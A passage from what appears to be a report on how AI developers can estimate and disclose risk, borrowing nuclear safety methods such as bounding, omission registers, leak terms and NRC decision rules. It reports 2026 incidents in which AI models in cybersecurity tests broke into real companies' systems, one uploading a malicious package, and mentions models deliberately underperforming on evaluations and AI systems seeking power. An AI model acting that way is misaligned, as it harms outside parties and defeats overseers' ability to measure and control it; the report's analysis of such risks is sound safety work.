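Screening arguments can also become invalid. An operator may ignore tornadoes because a barrier protects its equipment from flying debris, but that argument fails if workers move the barrier. Similarly, a developer might drop a scenario because its AI model has no internet access, then add web browsing in a product update six months later.

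The third option is to narrow the application. A plant operator whose risk model omits fires can limit its proposed change to equipment that plays no part in protecting the plant from fires. An AI developer whose risk model omits harm by autonomous agents can release its AI model as a chat service without tools. This option should be used more in AI, because a reviewer can check a restriction more easily than an argument about an unknown number. But it reduces revenue, so developers will usually prefer to argue that the risk is small.

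### What is the worst credible case?

Bounding is the most cautious form of quantitative screening. The analyst assumes both the worst outcome that relevant experts would believe on a sound technical basis and the highest credible frequency, and checks whether the risk would matter even then. If only one of the two is at its limit, Drouin and colleagues call the analysis "conservative" instead of bounding.

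Suppose a developer's estimate for the two-step example leaves out attackers who buy stolen access and so skip the first step. The developer is sure that they make at most one of the 1,000 attempts each year. With the mean success probability for the second step, 0.0027, they add 0.0027 attacks a year to the estimate of 0.007, for a total of 0.0097, just below the threshold of 0.01. This analysis is conservative but not bounding, because the developer used an average for the second step. With the 95th percentile, 1 in 100, they add 0.01 and the total is 0.017. The omitted route fails the bounding test, so the developer has to model it.

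A bound also fails if it covers only part of the range of possible accidents. Drouin and colleagues imagine a PRA that omits loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. An analyst who considered only breaks from 8 to 24 inches wide would not have bounded the risk, because a smaller or larger break might be worse. Small breaks can be worse because the reactor may stay at high pressure, which prevents the pumps that deliver the most water from injecting it. The accident at Three Mile Island began as a small leak through a relief valve that stuck open. The analyst would also need the combined frequency of every omitted break size.

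A developer that considers only organised criminal groups leaves out states, which are more skilled, and amateurs, who are far more numerous. Either could do more harm than the criminal groups.

Pipe breaks have a natural upper limit, since no break can be larger than the largest pipe. Some AI risks also have a limit that doesn't depend on the AI model. Thieves can't take more money than the accounts contain, for example. A developer can do a genuine bounding analysis for these risks. Other risks have no useful upper limit. The worst credible pandemic would kill many millions of people, so a developer could only show that the risk is acceptable by bounding its probability, and that bound would depend on what experts find credible. Expert views of what is credible also go out of date quickly in AI, as SaferAI's "hypothetical" perfect Cybench score did within about six months. It would be more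 honest for a developer to say that nobody has bounded the risks without a useful limit.

### What protects against omissions nobody has noticed?

Drouin and colleagues write that unknown failure modes "cannot be addressed analytically", whether or not the analysis uses probabilities, so the NRC relies on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, Wortman and Kee (2022) argue mathematically that the probability of an undiscovered failure mode is undefined given what engineers know now, as well as hard to estimate. They represent engineers' knowledge as a body of information that grows over time. Roughly, engineers can calculate the chance that a protection will fail when an accident begins only if their information would tell them whether that accident had begun. This is possible for a known failure mode, because they know what to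 look for, but not for an undiscovered one. Wortman and Kee add that the usual calculations implicitly assume that engineers have already found every failure mode that matters.

They conclude that quantitative risk estimates are always too optimistic. Leaving out a contributor can only lower an estimate, but the total can still be too high if cautious assumptions elsewhere in the model, such as SaferAI's assumption that safeguards have no effect, outweigh what is missing. Their argument also allows using the past rate of surprises as a rough guide to the future rate, as long as nobody mistakes it for the probability of a particular failure.

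Their example comes from the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant in the United States. On December 18, 1995, an electrical fault shut down one of its reactors, which was running at full power. Three of the 57 control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, came to rest about three inches above the bottom of the core. The rods had passed a test after the last refuelling, but it timed their fall only until they began to brake, and they stuck after that point. Investigators found that fuel assemblies of a new design could buckle after use, and other plants soon had similar events. Nobody had anticipated this failure, but the reactor still shut down safely because its designers had given the rods more stopping power than necessary. The plant then carried out extra tests, and its supplier changed the fuel design.

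AI developers don't know how to build a measured safety margin into a model's behaviour. They can only apply a margin to the release decision, for instance by releasing a model only if its estimated risk is at most a tenth of the threshold. This margin allows for error in the estimate, but unlike the spare stopping power of a nuclear reactor's control rods, it doesn't stop anything from going wrong.

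Defence in depth carries over better. A developer can combine account checks, filters on requests, review of suspicious use, and warnings to likely targets. These layers protect against surprises only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two filters each miss one harmful request in 100. If their misses are unrelated, one harmful request in 10,000 gets past both. If the developer trained both on the same examples, the second filter might miss a tenth of what the first one misses, and one in 1,000 would get through.

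Monitoring also protects against only some surprises. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a fire watch, a person who patrols an area where a fire barrier is faulty or missing. The patrol helps against fires that grow slowly but is useless against a high-energy electrical arc. Similarly, staff who review suspicious conversations once a day could catch a criminal who spends weeks preparing an attack, but not an AI agent that completes one in an hour.

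Drouin and colleagues also warn that a plant should set monitoring targets it can realistically check with the amount of data it will produce. In the two-step example, it would take about 300 years without a successful attack to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01 a year. Monitoring the early steps of an attack is much more informative. The same risk model predicts that about three attackers a year will get through the first step, so if target companies report thirty, the developer learns within a year that its risk model is badly wrong.

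### What nuclear risk models left out

Nuclear risk assessments have had large omissions, many of which people had already noticed. The Reactor Safety Study covered only internal events, such as equipment failures, in a reactor running at power (Zhu, 2004, *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*). Analysts added fires and earthquakes to probabilistic risk assessments between 1975 and 1992, and later added accidents during shutdown.

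Zhu breaks down the estimated core damage frequency of one US plant by cause. Earthquakes account for 57% and fires for 17%, so a model that left out both would have underestimated the frequency by a factor of about four. In a similar breakdown by operating mode, shutdown and refuelling contribute 34%, which a model of only full-power operation would miss.

Some omissions are harder to see than a missing hazard. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Risk models of the time included human error, but they mostly covered operators failing to act rather than taking the wrong action for reasons that seemed good to them.

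The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi came from an omission that people inside TEPCO, the plant's owner, knew about. The plant was prepared for tsunami waves of about 6 metres, and the one that hit it was about 14 metres. TEPCO's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company asked for further study instead of building protection. The flood disabled most of the emergency generators and electrical panels at once, so safety layers that looked independent failed together. An analyst can miss omissions that other people know about, so a developer's list of omissions should include those raised by its security staff, testers and outside critics.

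One can also compare predicted with observed core damage. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, there had been five severe core melts, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. That rate is about seven times the Reactor Safety Study's figure of one per 20,000, or about four times if Fukushima counts as a single accident. If the study's figure had applied to every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

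But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study was about American reactors and Chernobyl's design was very different. Without Chernobyl, the chance of two or more accidents is about 16%, so that outcome is not especially surprising. The record suggests that the estimate was too low, but even after more than fifty years and hundreds of reactors, it is still unclear by how much. AI developers will have to judge the completeness of their risk models with much less evidence.

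### What SaferAI left out, and the incidents of 2026

The SaferAI team disclosed its omissions unusually clearly. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and they admit that the nine they chose favour attacks that have been common in the past. Experts had suggested that AI could bring entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with AI-written worms. The team set these aside because it thought novel scenarios were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

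They also acknowledge the importance of the leak term, the chance that an attack succeeds by an unmodelled route, which they set to zero for simplicity. They say another omission could be very large. If evaluators fail to draw out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every scenario will understate the risk. They expect that the probability of this, if included, would influence the results more than any other input.

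Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first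 known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

SaferAI's formula would have assigned these incidents a risk of zero because it starts with the number of human attackers, and there were none. The omitted category therefore includes real incidents, and they appeared in less than a year.

However, the incidents don't show that SaferAI misjudged the size of the category. A handful of intrusions during tests is weak evidence about the category's share of annual losses, and novel scenarios may still be a small part of the total. The incidents weren't entirely unknown unknowns, since Murray and colleagues had named an AI agent as a possible attacker. Testers had given the models hacking tasks, so the models didn't set out to attack anyone on their own initiative. It was more surprising that a developer's own safety testing caused the accident. The number of incidents is also a minimum, because it includes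 only those that companies noticed and disclosed.

Drouin and colleagues expect nuclear analysts to walk through a plant and confirm that its layout matches their assumptions before they screen out a hazard. The AI equivalent, which might have helped here, would be to check what a test computer can connect to before assuming that it is isolated.

### Ways of disclosing an omission

The simplest form of disclosure is a register, which is a list of what the developer considered and left out, with reasons. In the two-step example, it might look like this:

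| Left out | Reason | Treatment | Reconsider when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who buy stolen access | No data on how many there are | Failed the bounding test; could add 0.01 attacks a year | Now |
| Theft of the model's weights | No accepted method | None; the estimate assumes no theft | Anyone breaks into the developer's systems |
| AI agents that attack without a human attacker | No record of how often | Narrowed; customers cannot run unsupervised agents | The developer lifts that limit |
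| Attacks on power grids | The AI model fails a necessary step in tests | Screened out | A new AI model passes those tests |

A reviewer can dispute each row of the register of omitted risks, and after an incident anyone can check whether the developer had considered that type of event. Zhu's work suggests adding a column for how much the result would change if the model included the item. The register covers only known omissions. Some entries might give attackers ideas, so a developer could give the full version to the regulator and publish a shorter one.

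A second form is a leak term greater than zero. If ℓ is the chance that an attempt succeeds by a route outside the model, the two-step model becomes, for small probabilities:

successful attacks per year = 1,000 × (p₁ × p₂ + ℓ)

With separate evidence for the two steps, the mean reaches the threshold of 0.01 when ℓ is about 3 in a million. A developer that calls this risk acceptable is therefore claiming that unmodelled routes succeed in fewer than about 3 in a million attempts. Stating this claim is useful even if nobody can estimate ℓ well.

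Murray and colleagues note that experts who judge a whole stage of an attack draw on implicit knowledge of many routes, and that breaking the stage into smaller steps inevitably misses some of them. A developer could therefore estimate the leak by asking experts to judge both the whole stage and its steps. If they put the whole stage at 1 in 500 and the detailed steps multiply to 1 in 1,000, the difference suggests a leak of about 1 in 1,000 for that stage. Some of the difference will be ordinary error, and it can't include routes that no expert has any inkling of.

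Developers can also count the past incidents they failed to anticipate. Suppose a developer has recorded 20 incidents, and 8 of them matched no scenario it had written down beforehand. If 40% of future attacks also fall outside its model, the true rate is the modelled rate divided by 0.6, which raises 0.007 to about 0.012 and past the threshold. The Good–Turing method doesn't need a list of scenarios. It estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events. With 50 incidents and 5 types seen once, the chance is about 10%.

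Both calculations assume that the future will resemble the past, which is doubtful when each new AI model can do more than the last. They also give a minor incident the same weight as a disaster. A company that searches hard for incidents will tend to find more surprises than one that doesn't, so the count should come with a description of the search. Even so, the count is the only one of these forms that uses evidence of how often the developer has failed to foresee an incident. Anthropic did something similar informally in 2026, when it raised its grade for the risk from misaligned models after the incidents.

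The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses food risks for the European Union. Its 2018 guidance on uncertainty asks scientists to express the combined effect of as many uncertainties as they can as a probability or range, and to describe the others in words. The description should say what the uncertainty is and why they couldn't quantify it. It should not say that the uncertainty is unlikely to matter, because that is a judgement about probability and belongs in the quantified part. Applied to AI, this rule would stop a company from writing that it has not assessed a risk but considers it remote. The company should give a number if it has grounds for calling the risk remote, and otherwise describe the risk without saying how likely it is.

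### Pairing imagined disasters with underwriters

The most ambitious proposal is to invent the missing scenarios systematically. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes that one team write detailed stories of AI disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. An agency would publish the story and the updated risk estimate, then begin another round. Each round would move one event from the unimagined category to the imagined one.

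One precedent is the US terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One scenario was a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, with a specified wind direction.

They also calculate what an analyst loses by not speculating. If an imagined type of event happens λ times a year and costs ξ on average, and the analyst has a chance π of noticing it anyway, the analyst underestimates the expected annual loss by an average of:

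(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For example, an event that happens once in 50 years and costs $5 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing it would underestimate the risk by $80 million a year on average. Carpenter and colleagues find that speculation is most valuable in the early rounds and when analysts would otherwise be slow to improve.

This result depends on the underwriters' errors averaging out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have never happened. The terrorism exercise is also only a partial precedent, because insurers provide losses and not probabilities, which are harder to estimate. The chance of a bomb at one particular corner in Atlanta is practically zero, so the scenario is useful only as a representative of a wider class of attacks, and somebody has to decide how wide that class is. Detailed scenarios also tend to feel more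 likely to readers, although each added detail makes a scenario less likely.

Carpenter and colleagues warn that frightening stories may inflate the estimates. They add in a footnote that analysts who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate the risks they haven't imagined. The proposal therefore seems better suited to filling a register than to calculating total risk. In either case, it is a good idea to have different people write the scenarios and estimate the risks, because people who have invented a scenario are poorly placed to judge how likely it is.

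### The boilerplate objection

If a standard required developers only to acknowledge unknown unknowns, they would probably write something like "There may be risks that we have not identified." Critics can fairly call such a statement boilerplate, because it is true of every AI model, no event could prove it wrong, and lawyers will copy it from one report to the next.

The other forms are harder to reduce to boilerplate because they should differ from one AI model to the next. A register changes when a developer adds web browsing, and the count of surprises changes after each incident. A developer can still fill a register with trivial omissions and leave out the embarrassing ones, but a later incident or a well-informed critic can expose this. Developers also have an incentive to list few omissions, since one that lists thirty may look more dangerous than a competitor that lists two. Reviewers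 can weaken this incentive by asking every developer about the same core set of scenarios.

Specific claims about completeness are useful because they can be shown to be wrong. For example, Lewis and colleagues could argue over the completeness of the Reactor Safety Study because its Executive Summary had made a specific claim about it.

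## When is a single number misleading?

Most readers will remember one number, even if the developer also reports intervals and a register of omissions. In the two-step example with shared evidence, an honest developer could publish the median, 0.001 attacks a year, or the mean, 0.050. Both come from the same distribution, but the median is a tenth of the threshold and the mean is five times the threshold.

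### Median and mean

The true rate is as likely to be above the median as below it. The mean is the average of all the rates the developer thinks possible, weighted by probability, so it is the expected number of attacks per year. The two are equal if the distribution is symmetrical, but risk estimates usually have a long upper tail because a rate can't fall below zero and can be very high. The tail raises the mean but not the median.

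For a lognormal distribution, the size of the gap depends only on s, the standard deviation of the logarithm:

mean = median × exp(s²/2)

95th percentile = median × exp(1.645 × s)

In the example, s is about 2.8, so the mean is 50 times the median. The 90% interval runs from 0.00001 to 0.1 attacks a year, and the mean lies at about the 92nd percentile. A developer that publishes only the mean, 0.050, gives a figure it thinks is probably too high. If it publishes only the median, 0.001, it leaves out the 1% chance that the true rate is above roughly 0.7 attacks a year, which accounts for about two-thirds of the mean.

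Nuclear estimates are usually less skewed. Drouin and colleagues give guidance for PRAs in which the mean typically falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. For a lognormal distribution, that puts the 95th percentile at about 6 to 16 times the median, compared with 100 times in the two-step example. A nuclear regulator that sees only the mean therefore sees a moderately cautious figure from the main body of the distribution.

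With enough skew, the mean lies above the whole interval. It exceeds the 95th percentile when s²/2 is greater than 1.645 × s, which happens once s exceeds 3.29 and the 95th percentile is more than about 224 times the median. Adding a third step to the example, with the same probability and the same evidence, produces this result. The median is then one attack in a million years, the 95th percentile is 0.001 attacks a year, and the mean is about 0.006 attacks a year.

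A mean this far above the median also depends on the upper tail, the part of the distribution that the developer knows least about. Suppose the 95th percentile for each step in the original example were 20 times the median instead of 10. The median result would still be 0.001, but the mean would rise from 0.050 to about 0.5, even with each probability capped at 1. Few experts could say with confidence whether 10 or 20 is right. Where the mean and median differ this much, the developer should publish both, along with the interval.

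A single average can also mislead for simpler measurements. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, use a rule of thumb from employment law that treats a hiring process as unfair if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. They imagine two AI tools that both average a ratio of 0.85, which is above the threshold. The tool with more variable results is over 60% more likely to produce an unfair outcome. If the average is 0.75, below the threshold, more variation makes an unfair outcome less likely. In their review of published fairness evaluations of hiring tools, 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

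### Zero failures in a thousand tests

Suppose testers send an AI model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If a model has no failures in a large number of independent trials, n, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A test of 1,000 requests with no failures is compatible with a true rate of three in 1,000. If the model receives a million similar requests a year, that rate could mean 3,000 harmful answers. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

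A risk model needs a distribution for the failure rate, and the bound of 0.003 is not a best guess of that rate. An analyst who considered every failure rate equally likely before the test should have a mean estimate of 1/(n + 2) after it, or about 1 in 1,000. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives about 1 in 2,000. The difference between these estimates matters far less than the difference between either one and zero. If one step in a chain is assigned a probability of zero, the risk estimate for the whole chain is zero, however likely the other steps are.

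The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what attackers will try. A test set of 1,000 requests might consist of ten questions, each reworded a hundred times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the testers have effectively run only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%. Attackers look for wordings that work, so a random sample of requests will understate their success.

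### Averages of people who disagree

Suppose half of a panel thinks a step succeeds once in 10 attempts and the other half thinks it succeeds once in 100,000. The mean is 1 in 20, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 1 in 1,000. Nobody on the panel believes either figure, and a reader who sees only one of them can't tell that the panel is split.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. The Forecasting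 Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later ran a smaller study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. More data about AI models would not settle those disagreements, so a pooled figure would hide the study's most important finding.

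### Carlsmith's 5% and its recalculation

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe step by step. It covers only catastrophes before 2070 in which AI systems seek power against their makers' intentions. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last column gives the combined answers of 21 people with strong forecasting records who considered the same steps in 2023.

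| Step | Original estimate | Forecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform people at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
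| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the forecasters' pooled probabilities for the six steps gives 0.2%, but they gave 1% for the whole argument. This is probably because people who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high ones for others, and pooling each step separately loses that pattern.

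Carlsmith warns that multiplying the probabilities of six steps can understate the risk. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, so they may treat the later ones as more independent than they are. They are also reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so each added step tends to lower the result. Six steps at 90% each, for example, multiply to only 53%. Since a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, the product is also a lower bound, which Carlsmith would raise by a percentage point or two. By May 2022, Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10%.

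Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own overall probabilities, ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to at least 77% (the AI safety researcher Nate Soares). The median is about 3% and the mean about 17%. The two highest estimates account for 70% of the mean, so the mean would be much lower if those two reviewers had declined to take part.

Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that estimates like Carlsmith's are misleading because they use a single value for each step. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The survey used a similar chain of steps, but assumed that advanced AI will be invented and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, and in each one picked a respondent's answer at random for every step. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations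 and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

The low results come from multiplying probabilities. If one step has a probability of 1%, the product can't exceed 1%, because no other step can exceed 100%. A chain of uncertain steps therefore produces many low results and a few high ones.

This is a sound account of the skew, but critics quickly found two problems with the headline. The first is that Bates averaged the simulations with the geometric mean of the odds, which converts each probability into odds, averages their logarithms and converts the result back. Tests on past forecasts support using this method to pool several people's opinions about one event, but it doesn't give the overall probability when the simulations represent different ways the world might be. Bates's results gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%. Those cases alone add at least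 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, so it must be higher than the headline 1.6%.

The second problem is the shuffling of answers, which SaferAI avoided by using one expert per run. Suppose one expert gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer picks an expert separately for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%. Bates called this the strongest argument against the method and recalculated the survey result with each respondent's answers kept together:

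| | Answers shuffled | Answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The type of average matters much more here than the shuffling. The ordinary mean, with each respondent's answers kept together, is the right average for the overall probability. It gives 17.3%, close to the figure Bates set out to correct. Critics also pointed out that a model in which humanity must get several things right to survive would raise the estimate, much as a model in which disaster requires several conditions lowers it.

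Bates's broader advice to look at the distribution still holds despite these objections. In one of Bates's examples, a house has a fire risk of about 10% a year because a bad electrician may have wired it. If that electrician did the work, the risk is 50%, and otherwise it is 1%. The owner could buy insurance priced for a 10% risk, but it would be better to find out who did the wiring. A developer with a 21% chance of being over its threshold is in a similar position. One good experiment might settle whether it is over, but a single figure doesn't show that.

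### Numbers that have lost their conditions

The forecasters who gave 1% for Carlsmith's argument also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The 6% figure covers the period up to 2200 and assumes that AI with general human-level abilities arrives by 2070, which they thought only 40% likely. Both numbers are reasonable summaries of their opinions, but quoting either without its dates and assumptions would mislead.

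A single risk estimate can mislead when it leaves out the conditions it depends on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also strengthened their safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

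Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who quoted 0.3% after that was using an estimate the experts made without knowing that AI had met one of their own conditions for a fivefold higher risk.

Replacing 0.3% with 1.5% would be too simple, though. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked another panel to predict the laboratory trial of novices. That panel's median probability of a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the condition had been met by then. The second panel had different members and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, but the first panel may still have overestimated how much a test result would change its members' minds.

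The 95% confidence intervals in the study's charts are for the median expert's estimate. With a large enough panel, such an interval would shrink almost to nothing, even if 60% of the experts put the risk at 0.01% and the other 40% put it at 5%. A reader could easily mistake a narrow interval for a sign that the experts agree or that the risk is well understood.

The same caution applies to a more recent estimate from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The highest result was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI models' dangerous capabilities by late 2030, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval, too, covers only uncertainty in the panel's average, not the spread of opinion or the chance that the panel is wrong. Saeri and colleagues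 say in a footnote that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

The figure applies only if organisations and governments add no AI-specific safeguards beyond current ones. It also depends on an unusually broad definition of "catastrophic", which includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, according to Carlsmith's report, so a financial loss well short of that would qualify. Someone who hears "a one in five chance of catastrophe" will probably imagine the million deaths. The experts may also have had different kinds of harm in mind, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

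The 24 figures also cannot be combined into one overall probability. The experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the risks and more than 5% for the others. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be nearly 90%. But the experts were surely counting some of the same disasters under several headings. For example, an AI model that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The figures are more useful for ranking the risks, which was the purpose of the study.

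### Are such probabilities worth stating at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are none for human extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster could back up with a good record on other questions.

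One argument is that a forecaster's track record can't show whether they are good at estimating very small probabilities. If one forecaster always gave the true probability, and a second did the same but never went below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts, or even a trillion, to show reliably under the common scoring rules that the first was better.

Those numbers apply when the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. That is a lot, but forecasting organisations could manage it. But it would not solve the first problem, because someone good at estimating the chance of a plane crash may have no special insight into AI.

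Narayanan and Kapoor also connect the problem to skew. Common scoring rules reward a forecaster who considers a wide range of values possible for reporting the mean, while the median may be closer to what people understand by a "true belief". Two forecasters with identical views could therefore report 5% and 0.1% because they interpreted the question differently. A survey can prevent this by asking for a distribution.

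Carlsmith says the probabilities should be "held very lightly", but that they are better than a phrase such as "significant risk" for communicating a best guess and helping others to disagree with it. The reviews support this. Thorstad and Soares both think it likely that the technology will arrive by 2070, but Thorstad gives a 0.1% chance to the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build, and Soares gives 95% to a similar claim. Two essays that called the risk "remote" and "grave" would not have located the disagreement so precisely. Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that probabilities for unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy.

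The critics are right that a bare probability of extinction shouldn't decide a law. But they also argue in their essay that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about a future with no close precedent. Without numbers, people still have to weigh how likely things are, but their reasoning is harder to inspect.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also weaker for the estimates a developer would make under a standard. Fraud and ransomware have many past cases, even if AI is changing them, and a forecast of next year's attacks can be checked within a year or so. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, and ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence. Estimates of the risk of pandemics started with AI's help are closer to the extinction case.

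Some researchers look for options between giving a single probability and giving no number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) encourages policymakers to use tools for handling uncertainty that don't ask experts for a probability. Wilson and colleagues describe how an analyst can give a range, such as 25% to 50%, when the evidence doesn't justify a single value, and can also rate the knowledge behind an estimate as strong, moderate or weak. The rating seems especially useful for AI, because a 1% estimate based on 10,000 recorded incidents would otherwise look the same as one based on five people's guesses.

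### When one number is enough

A single number can be enough if it is a well-founded mean far below the threshold. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative has at most a 1 in k chance of being at least k times its mean. So if the mean is a tenth of the threshold, the chance that the true rate reaches the threshold is at most 10% whatever the shape of the distribution, and at most 1.6% if the distribution is lognormal. A median that far below the threshold doesn't guarantee this. In the two-step example, the median is also a tenth of the threshold, but the true rate has a 21% chance of exceeding the threshold.

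The guarantee depends on an accurate mean, and the mean comes out too low if the developer ignores shared evidence. This error is much smaller when the inputs are well known. If the 95th percentile for each of two steps is only 1.5 times the median, ignoring the correlation between them lowers the mean by about 6%.

Suppose a developer has thousands of recorded cases of one kind of fraud, knows both steps precisely, and has checked that no credible alternative model changes the result much. Its mean estimate is 0.0005 successful attacks a year, against a threshold of 0.01. Publishing the whole distribution would add almost nothing to the decision. The developer would only need to state that the figure is a mean and list its assumptions about safeguards, users and dates.

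## Must a wide interval be carried through to the decision?

A risk estimate can be a whole distribution, but the decision is usually whether to release an AI model, restrict it or hold it back. US nuclear regulators mostly decide on the mean, and look closely at the width of the distribution only when the mean is near the threshold. This rule works well for reactors but is less safe for AI misuse, where the distributions are wider and the developer has fewer backup safeguards if the estimate is wrong.

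### How the NRC uses the mean

In Regulatory Guide 1.174, last revised in 2018, the NRC explains how it judges a change that a plant's operator wants to make, such as testing some valves less often. The operator calculates how much the change would raise the frequency of core damage. The NRC calls an increase of less than one in a million a year very small. It considers an increase of up to one in 100,000 a year only if the operator can reasonably show that the plant's total core damage frequency is below one in 10,000 a year, and it doesn't normally consider anything larger. These limits apply to the mean estimates.

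The NRC made the lines between these ranges "intentionally blurry" so that its staff can use their judgement. But when an operator is allowed to approve a change itself, the guideline is a strict limit, and any change with a result above it has to go to the NRC. AI developers approve most of their own releases, so a sharp line suits them better.

Drouin and colleagues sort requests into four regimes by the distance between the mean and the guideline:

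| Regime | Mean compared with the guideline | What the NRC's staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About a tenth of it or less | Check the monitoring plan and any relevant peer-review findings; generally no audit |
| 2 | Within a factor of ten, but not close | Look harder at how the operator resolved the findings; an audit is unlikely |
| 3 | Slightly below or slightly above | Expect compensating measures; probably audit the main issues in the risk model |
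| 4 | Clearly above | Usually refuse, unless the change lowers the plant's overall risk |

The staff classify a request by the mean of the distribution, so a request with a mean in Regime 2 counts as Regime 2 even if the 95th percentile is in Regime 3, which is worse. They examine the distribution more closely only when the mean is in Regime 3.

For a lognormal distribution, the 95th percentile is never more than about 3.9 times the mean, however wide the distribution is, because widening it also raises the mean. In Regime 1, where the mean is at most a tenth of the guideline, the 95th percentile is therefore below the guideline too. This result accounts only for the uncertainty that the analyst included in the distribution, and the NRC asks operators to deal with model and completeness uncertainty separately.

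### Why the NRC chose the mean

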